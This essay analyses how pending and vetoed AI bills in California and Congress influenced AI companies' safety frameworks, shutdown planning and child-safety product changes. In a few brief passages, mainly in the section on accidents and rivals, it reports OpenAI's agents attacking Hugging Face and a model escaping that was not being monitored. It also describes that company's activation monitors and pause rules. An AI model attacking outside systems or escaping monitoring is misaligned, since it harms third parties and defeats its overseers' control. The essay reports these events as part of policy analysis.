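None of the accord's promises with deadlines mentions shutting down a model, though companies could include shutdown in the plans for technical controls that they must announce by 31 December.

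Developers sometimes hold back models voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 because of safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But halting a rollout is different from being able to shut down a model that is already running. SB 1047 would also have required developers to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, so that the decision would not depend entirely on who was in charge at the time.

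A basic shutdown is technically easy when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the company can turn them off. Deciding when to do it, and being willing to, is harder. OpenAI noticed irregularities before its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a switch would not have helped until someone understood what was happening. A sudden shutdown would also hurt customers who build the model into their products, which gives managers a reason to wait for more evidence.

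Audits have commercial and political advantages that a shutdown switch lacks. A company can show an auditor's report to customers and investors, which may reassure them or make them willing to pay more. The company can also start with a small audit and expand it later. Non-profits and specialist firms want to do audits, and they have an interest in lobbying for laws that require them. A switch brings in no revenue, its benefits are invisible unless something goes badly wrong, and few businesses have a reason to campaign for it.

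This could change quickly if California passes the agencies' proposals. Like SB 1047, they would require companies to have shutdown protocols, but they would also require independent verification that the protocols work. The state would gain a new power to order a shutdown, which would weaken managers' incentive to wait, since officials could act if they hesitated. Developers that expect Becerra to keep his promise now have a reason, for the first time since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, to start building and testing a shutdown system.

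## Child safety: chatbot bills and changes to products

Chatbot companies change their products in public, so their responses to child-safety bills are easier to date than a frontier developer's testing or security work. Anyone can also compare a new parental control with what a bill would have required. Between August 2025 and January 2026, several large chatbot companies added protections for minors while California legislators and Congress considered stricter rules. But the companies were also facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers and questions from federal and state regulators.

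### What AB 1064 would have banned

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
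- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of the facts or the child's safety
- optimising for engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards

The bill took its definition of a companion chatbot from a New York law. The definition covered systems that remember personal details, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a conversation about private matters, so general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT could qualify. Until 2027, the ban would have protected only users the company knew were children, and after that, everyone the company had not reasonably determined to be an adult.

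AB 1064's "foreseeably capable" standard is very strict. Suppose a chatbot made by Halden, the fictional developer, gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations with teenagers. If teenagers have three million conversations with it a day, Halden can foresee about three dangerous answers daily. Halden could cite the low rate in its defence under a rule that required reasonable precautions, but the bill's wording seems to leave no room for that.

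A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that the developer of a general-purpose model could comply with the bill only by shutting out everyone under 18. Its example was advice on healthy eating, which is harmless to most teenagers but might reinforce an eating disorder that a user hasn't disclosed. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and "other safe beneficial uses", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

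### The veto and SB 243

Governor Newsom largely accepted the industry's argument. In his veto message of 13 October 2025, he called the behaviour on the list "abhorrent" but said the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He thought teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on a bill the following year that would build on SB 243, which he had signed hours earlier, as Newsday reported.

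SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires much less. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), companion chatbot companies must have a protocol to prevent content that promotes suicide and refer users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A company could meet several of these duties by adding notices, without changing how its chatbot forms relationships with users.

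CCIA opposed SB 243 at first but supported it after amendments, while child-safety groups withdrew their support, CalMatters (2025) reported. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

AB 1064 may have helped SB 243 pass because companies feared AB 1064 more. CCIA praised SB 243 for not creating "an overbroad ban on AI products", which was its objection to AB 1064. SB 243 also let Newsom reject AB 1064 without seeming to do nothing. However, nobody in the industry has described supporting SB 243 as a trade, and the amendments alone could explain the industry's support.

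### The GUARD Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, two weeks after the veto. It would ban AI companions for minors, whereas AB 1064 would have allowed them if a company could make them safe enough. According to Medill (2026), the GUARD Act would also require companies to verify the ages of all chatbot users and allow AI companies to be prosecuted for harming children. Senator Hawley's office said the crimes would include soliciting minors to commit self-harm or violence.

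Civil-liberties and privacy groups criticised the GUARD Act's wording as too broad (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). Hawley said the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026 despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*).

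The full Senate has not voted on the GUARD Act. In August, a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that these conflict with a House package that several senators consider "toothless". In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online-safety legislation with the annual defence bill, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* reported (Mollenkamp, 2026). The defence bill may be the GUARD Act's best remaining chance before the Act lapses on 3 January.

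### Six months of bills, lawsuits and product changes

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Press reports reveal Meta rules that let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | Scandal |
| 19 August | Elon Musk announces a Kids Mode for xAI's Grok, with content filters and a PIN | Product |
| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
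| 27 August | Senator Padilla cites the Raine case in a letter to colleagues supporting SB 243 | Bill |
| 2 September | OpenAI announces parental controls | Product |
| 5 September | California's attorney general tells OpenAI of "serious concerns" about children's use of ChatGPT | Regulator |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders several chatbot companies to explain how they protect children | Regulator |
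| 16 September | More families sue Character.AI, a Senate panel hears from parents, and OpenAI announces age prediction | Lawsuit, Congress, product |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases its parental controls | Product |
| 13 October | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 | Bill |
| 14 October | OpenAI's Sam Altman says age checks will allow erotica for verified adults | Product |
| 17 October | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters | Product |
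| 28 October | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act | Bill |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Product |
| 5 November | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | Law |
| 25 November | Character.AI's ban takes full effect | Product |
| 9 December | Attorneys general from 42 states write to 13 AI companies | Regulator |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Law |
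| 9 January | OpenAI and Common Sense Media merge their ballot measures | Ballot measure |
| 20 January | OpenAI begins a wide release of age prediction | Product |
| 23 January | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters | Product |

Bills, lawsuits and letters came so often in these months that almost any product change would have closely followed one of them. The content of each change is therefore a better guide to what prompted it than its date is.

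### OpenAI's parental controls

The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. A week after they sued, OpenAI said parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.

AB 1064 would not have required any of these changes. Its test was whether a chatbot might harm a child, and a parent could not have consented to a dangerous one. SB 243 does not require parental controls either, but the Raines had asked the court to order them, along with age verification. The lawsuit is therefore the best explanation for the controls, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also links the two.

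The bill may have affected the release date. OpenAI launched the controls while AB 1064 was awaiting Newsom's decision, when a company hoping for a veto would have wanted to show him that it was already protecting children. But OpenAI had promised the controls on 2 September, before either chamber's final vote, and Newsom did not mention companies' own protections in his veto message.

### Age prediction

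OpenAI's age prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so. The company announced the plan on the day of the Senate hearing, according to a link to earlier coverage in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots*. The system is much closer to what the bills required than the parental controls are. AB 1064 would have made companies determine users' ages from 2027, and the GUARD Act would require verification, which is stricter than an estimate.

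OpenAI said it wanted to give teenagers an experience suited to their age. It also had a commercial reason to identify which users were adults. The day after the veto, Altman said the company would allow more adult content, "like erotica for verified adults", once it had rolled out age-gating more fully. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, quotes her accusing the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety.

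OpenAI went ahead with age prediction after AB 1064 failed, but the bill could still have influenced the original plan. Other reasons are enough to explain the decision, however. OpenAI needed age prediction in order to relax its rules for adults, including those on adult content, and it still faced the lawsuit and pressure over children from several other governments and courts.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The principles prohibit the models from engaging in romance with these users, encouraging emotional dependence, or claiming to be human or sentient. AB 1064 overlaps with only some of these prohibitions. They most closely match the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a few weeks later, which targeted simulated romance and emotional dependency. Pressure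 from the ballot campaign may have influenced the principles, though the December letter from the attorneys general had also complained of chatbots pursuing romances with children and claiming to be real people.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, so it was more exposed to these bills than a company with many other products. On 29 October 2025, one day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

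This is the closest match between a bill and a product change in the period. The change went further than AB 1064, which would have allowed safe companions, and did roughly what the GUARD Act would have required. But a company is unlikely to have planned such a change in a day, so any influence from Congress more likely came from the September hearing, where a mother who was suing Character.AI testified. Halfteck would call the hearing an anticipatory threat, because a bill was easy to foresee.

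The theory of legislative threats still explains the ban poorly. Companies try to forestall a law to avoid the burden it would impose, but Character.AI took on most of that burden itself. Preparing early for the GUARD Act also made little sense, because the bill had only just started moving through Congress and might never pass. OpenAI and Meta, which the bill would also have covered, did not ban teenagers from open-ended chat.

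The lawsuits were a more immediate danger to Character.AI. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, had sued the company in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. More families sued in September. Each month that minors kept using the chatbot could have added to the company's liability, whatever Congress did. AlgeriaTech reported that Character.AI and Google settled several of these cases in January 2026.

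Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. That explanation is consistent with the FTC's orders, but a company in the middle of litigation would have been reluctant to say that lawsuits had influenced it. The lawsuits probably mattered most, followed by the regulators. The GUARD Act may have affected which day the company chose for the announcement.

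### Meta's AI characters

Meta announced its parental controls four days after the veto, so it was not trying to influence Newsom's decision. Parents would be able to limit which AI characters their teenagers could use, set daily time limits and see summaries of the conversations. Under AB 1064, Meta would have had to make sure the characters were safe, whether or not a parent used the settings.

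In January 2026, Meta went further and said teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. It said parents had asked for more insight and control. The pause came close to the GUARD Act's ban on companions, but Meta described it as temporary and kept its general AI assistant available to teenagers.

The leaked chatbot rules explain the October controls better than either bill does. By January, the FTC and 42 attorneys general were also asking questions, and Meta was days from trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. The GUARD Act had not yet reached a committee vote.

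xAI's Kids Mode came before the Raine lawsuit and the FTC's orders, so neither can have caused it. AB 1064 was pending at the time, but filters for mature topics and a PIN are ordinary features of children's products and match none of the bill's more unusual demands.

State laws already in force could also explain changes that companies made after 5 November. Governor Hochul wrote to AI companies that month to remind them of New York's new requirements, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). A company that added a crisis-referral message that winter could have done so only to comply with the law in New York or California.

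### From the veto to a ballot measure

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." It then tried to bypass Newsom with a ballot initiative, which goes to a popular vote if enough Californians sign a petition and which the governor can't veto.

OpenAI responded with a competing ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's contained new bans on what children could use. Under both measures, the one with more votes would override the other. A weaker competing measure can therefore protect a company even if voters like both, because it may get more votes and override the stronger one.

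The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the Act would have required companies to use technology to establish users' ages, given parents more control and banned advertising aimed at children. It would also have prohibited manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. OpenAI therefore accepted more than it had originally proposed, within three months of AB 1064's defeat.

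Government Technology described the merged measure as partly a response to the lessons of AB 1064. The vetoed bill supplied the measure's subject, an aggrieved sponsor, and a record of what the legislature had been willing to pass. The threat of a ballot campaign gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate, which the bill alone could no longer do after the veto.

Other child-safety advocates objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI, LAist reported. The group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the partnership but said "The legislature's role remains unchanged", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After a coalition published an open letter against the measure in March, OpenAI and Common Sense halted it. By 26 March, Common Sense was backing a new bill in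 the legislature, according to its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026).

### What became law in September 2026

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the new bill, SB 1119, and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Assembly committee said the bill built on the framework in the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, the day he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, according to Kuang. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers most of the subjects on AB 1064's list but drops that bill's central ban.

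| AB 1064 | SB 1119 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No companion for children if it is foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour | Risk assessment before release and reasonable measures against harmful behaviour | Weakened |
| No encouraging self-harm, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating | Covers the same subjects | Kept |
| No unsupervised therapy or discouraging children from seeking help | No diagnosis or treatment except by regulated medical products, and the same rule on seeking help | Mostly kept |
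| No encouraging illegal activity | Covers harm to others and drug use, but not crime in general | Narrowed |
| No erotic or sexually explicit interactions | No obscene or sexual abuse material, and no simulated romantic interest | Partly narrower, partly broader |
| No putting validation ahead of facts or safety | No excessive praise or flattery | Narrowed |
| No optimising for engagement over safety | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications off | Replaced by specific limits |
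| Reasonable age checks from 2027 | Use age information from devices and app stores, or protect every user as if a child | Kept in another form |
| No audits or parental controls | Both required | Added |

A company that bars children altogether avoids most of SB 1119's duties, though it must still check users' ages and explain how it does so. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to bar children, as Character.AI did, even though Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 partly because he feared that companies would shut teenagers out.

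SB 1119 also removes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors, such as break reminders every three hours. The removal has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, while most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. Unless another law covers those six months, California will require less of companies during that time than it does now.

OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, the day the legislature passed it. In O'Leary (2026), *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, the company praised the bill for preserving "responsible uses" of ChatGPT's memory. The June version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent chose otherwise. The final law also requires memory to be off by default, but lets companies leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective guardrails.

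Late amendments also narrowed families' right to sue. The final text no longer mentions punitive damages, which the June version allowed, and a family claiming emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. Politico reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the week before the vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. It is unclear whether OpenAI caused any of the changes.

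OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, less than two weeks before the final vote. It automatically applies stricter protections to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The Senate had already passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, so OpenAI had good reason to expect a law and may have been preparing for it. The timing of the launch could also have helped it argue for keeping features such as memory. This is stronger evidence than anything from 2025 that a pending bill influenced a product, but SB 1119 did pass. AB 1064 contributed indirectly, through the campaign and negotiations that followed its veto.

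AB 1064, which took its definition of a companion from an earlier New York law, also influenced later legislation in that state. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* would restrict chatbots that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". This is very close to AB 1064's unusual wording, and the California committee says the New York bill builds on it. New York lawmakers approved the bill on 5 June 2026 and sent it to Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

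### Whether the protections work

OpenAI's first parental controls were easy to avoid. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them within minutes in October 2025 by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction could help, because it doesn't depend on a teenager keeping a linked account, but it may miss some teenagers and wrongly restrict some adults.

Users can also evade bans by opening new accounts. After OpenAI's systems flagged posts about gun violence by Jesse Van Rootselaar, the company banned her account. She later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI discovered only after the shooting that she had opened another account. She was 18 by then, so this was not a failure of the protections for minors, but those protections also depend on recognising a returning user.

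The companies have kept their main protections. In August 2026, ten months after the veto, OpenAI was still promoting its parental controls, age prediction and principles for under-18s, and had built a separate version for teenagers on top of them. The Assembly committee's July analysis still listed Character.AI's ban and Meta's controls. Lawsuits and new state laws gave the companies plenty of reason to keep these protections, so the fact that they did is weak evidence about AB 1064's influence.

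Better evidence on whether the protections work may take years. SB 1119 requires an outside auditor to describe the tests a company has run on its safeguards, but the first audits are not due until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers many specialist companion services. The public will see only a high-level summary, so parents may still not learn how often a chatbot fails.

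## The case that unpassed bills leave little behind

Sceptics can argue from three premises. Developers had the main safety practices before any bill demanded them, so the bills copied existing practice. Other factors, such as accidents, lawsuits, enacted laws, customers and rivals, better explain later changes. Any changes the bills did prompt weakened once the threat of legislation was gone.

The premise about weakening is hard to reconcile with the other two. If Halden, the fictional developer, cancels an audit because a bill has died, the bill must have been keeping the audit going. Showing that practices weaken when bills die therefore also shows that bills work for a while. The three premises are consistent only if most practices did not depend on a bill and the few that did were short-lived.

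### Who had the practices first

The sceptics are right about safety frameworks. OpenAI dates its first one to December 2023, two months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. Anthropic, which published the first framework, recalls hoping that such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws" (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, writing for the policy institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that company frameworks did serve as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe.

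The best reply is that a bill based on what leading developers already do can still improve the practices of companies that lag behind. Anthropic didn't need SB 1047 to write a safety framework, but a company without one might have. There is little evidence that unpassed bills have had this effect, though. Most of the late adopters published their frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline, and xAI adopted SB 53's definitions only after that bill had become law.

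SB 1047 also made demands that were new to the industry, such as yearly compliance audits and 72-hour incident reports. Developers mostly ignored these demands while the bill was pending, which on balance supports the sceptics' view that unpassed bills leave little behind.

### Accidents, rivals and European law

The most expensive new safety practice of 2026 followed an accident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and early evidence that a coming model called Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, but it mentions no bill or law.

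OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and these pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a critical alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company that spends $100 million on computing for such work would pay about $20 million more.

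Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it. More than two years of bills about catastrophic risk had not led the company to do so, but it changed its rules within weeks of the attack.

Companies also copy each other's safety practices to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible, and the process he describes doesn't depend on legislation.

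Enacted law, especially the European Union's AI Act, is a stronger rival explanation. The Act became law in the summer of 2024, before California's legislature passed SB 1047. Its duties for developers selling general-purpose models in Europe began a year later and did not depend on whether SB 1047 became law.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation helps separate European influence from American. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks, because persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported the criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included the subject again in the framework it wrote for California's law and the EU's code of practice. Only the EU code covers manipulation, so it is probably the reason OpenAI brought the subject back.

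European law put manipulation back into OpenAI's document but did not restore the test for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it, though it does for weapons and hacking. It also says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports show a similar influence. Since February 2026 the company has promised to publish one every three to six months. The reports cover the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that the contents look broadly consistent with the quarterly reports SB 53 requires and the safety reports in the European code.

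Those who think unpassed bills matter can answer that several causes often act together. Suppose an accident makes Halden willing to pay for one new safeguard, and a stalled bill has already made outside auditors the obvious choice. Halden would have done nothing without the accident, but the bill determined which safeguard it bought. Something like this may have happened with the audits that companies promised in the autumn of 2026. The argument is fair, but it makes the bill's influence very hard to disprove, and nobody at the companies has confirmed that influence.

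### What weakened, and when

If bills were the reason companies kept their safety practices, we would expect companies to have relaxed those practices soon after a bill died, but in most known cases they did not.

| Date | Change | Legislation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for reckless rivals | 16 days after the SB 1047 veto |
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card | SB 53 pending |
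| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI says it may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | SB 53 pending |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | SB 53 pending, moratorium on state laws before Congress |
| May 2025 | xAI misses its deadline for a full framework | New York's RAISE Act pending, moratorium on state laws before Congress |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | SB 53 in force, no comparable federal law |

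Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision is the only change that closely followed a bill's failure. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The new version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also decided to let six months of model improvements build up, instead of three, before a full round of tests. It said the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

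A rewrite of this size takes longer than sixteen days, although the timing does look suspicious. Anthropic may have held it back until it knew what would happen to SB 1047, but nobody has said so. The bill might not have prevented the change, because it let each developer write its own protocol. The new version was also stricter in some ways, since it added a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

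Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. Google published no safety information with the release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", and the next day a Google manager said the company considered the release experimental.

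The system card appeared on 16 April. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", Fortune reported. It did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A longer report followed in late June.

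British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, according to Fortune (2025). It had earlier called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but the promise set no deadline, so Google may have technically kept it. Still, a report that comes three weeks late is much less useful to someone deciding whether to use the model.

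No bill explains the delay. SB 1047 would have required Google to publish a safety protocol, but not a system card for each model. Fading political pressure could explain it, since the Biden administration, which had obtained the promise, had left office two months earlier. A rush to release a leading model would explain it just as well. The lapse was also temporary, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for new models well into 2026.

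OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

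The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could drop most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that has almost none. The requirement about overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

OpenAI added the clause more than six months after SB 1047 failed. The threat of state legislation was growing by then, because California's working group had just published a draft report calling for more transparency. The clause's wording suggests that OpenAI was responding to rivals, and Anthropic had already adopted a similar exception.

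In the same framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company found that Astra might already have reached that level, and the update was still unfinished. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, a change the company described as streamlining before a share sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said specialists in each risk now reported to its head of safety, but neither account involves a bill.

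xAI promised to replace its draft safety framework within three months, by May 2025, but took six. When it missed the deadline, New York was considering the RAISE Act, which would have required a framework. California's SB 53 did not include that requirement until July. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws might have made the New York bill seem less of a threat, but the Senate removed the moratorium in early July and xAI still took until August. The simplest explanation is that xAI gave the work a low priority and faced no penalty for being late.

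In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees able to do so hardly affected the risks the standard addressed. The change came just before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, that same month.

The largest retreat came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Later versions described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now lists the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following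 them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay an extremely capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe. Otherwise the company would only "strongly consider" a pause. It also replaced its commitment to protect future models against theft by foreign governments with an industry recommendation.

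Smaller revisions during 2026 strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July, it replaced its promise to show completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. The July version was still current in early December.

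This is the best case for the sceptics, because Anthropic itself partly blamed the lack of legislation. It had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable, but it found "an anti-regulatory political climate" and little progress in Washington. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The company also cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

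Even so, no particular bill had just failed. California and New York had enacted laws in the previous five months, but neither law required Anthropic's rivals to pause. The prospect of a federal law strong enough to bind every developer had faded. If Anthropic's explanation is honest, that prospect had helped sustain its pledge, and a serious federal bill might have kept the pledge in place longer. The case therefore supports the premise that safety practices weaken without the threat of legislation, but it undermines the broader claim that unpassed bills don't matter.

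Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use. The company has also met at least one of the non-binding goals it adopted with the new policy. That goal was to build an automated system at least as good at breaking its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, but it built the system without any bill requiring it.

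### Repeated measurements

Individual cases can mislead, because a critic will naturally collect the failures. Three projects have compared companies more than once.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. The sceptics would predict this pattern, since SB 1047 was pending during the last part of the rise and had failed before the average fell.

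However, the 2025 edition used different questions and added companies that are more secretive, such as xAI, so some of the fall comes from these changes. The index also gives a lot of weight to training data, computing power and how people use the models. SB 1047 would not have required developers to publish most of this information, so its defeat is unlikely to have made them stop publishing it.

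Grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index suggest the opposite. In December 2024, ten weeks after the veto, its experts gave Anthropic a C overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. By mid-2026 the experts found fuller safety frameworks at all five leading American developers, along with the weaker pause pledges. The index's criteria also changed between editions, and by late 2025 companies were preparing for SB 53 and the European rules. Still, the grades should have fallen if the veto had let developers relax.

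METR's comparison of safety policies covered twelve companies in March 2025. A year later, Williams and Freund also counted twelve that had adopted one. So the practice had stopped spreading, even though California and New York had debated and passed laws in the meantime. Companies hadn't withdrawn their policies in large numbers either. But a count like this misses changes in content, so Anthropic's policy would count the same before and after the pause pledge.

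Together, these measurements suggest that companies kept publishing safety documents but became more cautious about making burdensome commitments. This roughly matches the behaviour of the drug companies in the 1990s, which restrained their public list prices more than the prices customers actually paid.

### When a promise is worse than none

A stronger objection is that a promise made to avert a bill can leave the public worse off than no promise. It gives lawmakers a reason not to pass the bill, and the company can then weaken it once they have moved on.

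Suppose a law would prevent one serious accident a year at Halden, an AI developer, and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected number of accidents prevented over ten years is four. Halden then makes a voluntary promise that prevents one accident every two years, and the law's chances fall to 10%. The expected number rises to 5.5 if Halden keeps the promise for the whole decade, but falls to 1.9 if it drops the promise after two years. Halden would have to keep its promise for nearly seven years to match the original four.

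Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and many people had relied on it more than the text justified. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it, even though the exception for rivals made the pledge conditional. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and officials may have worried less about it, because of a pledge that was weaker than they thought.

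Outsiders also have no formal way to resist such a change. Rost rated developers' voluntary commitments as failing four of six tests of legitimate authority, including accountability, and pointed out that no outside body could object when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the last point is hard to dispute. Rost also warned that when one company weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow. Williams and Freund had the same worry about the pause pledge, since many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

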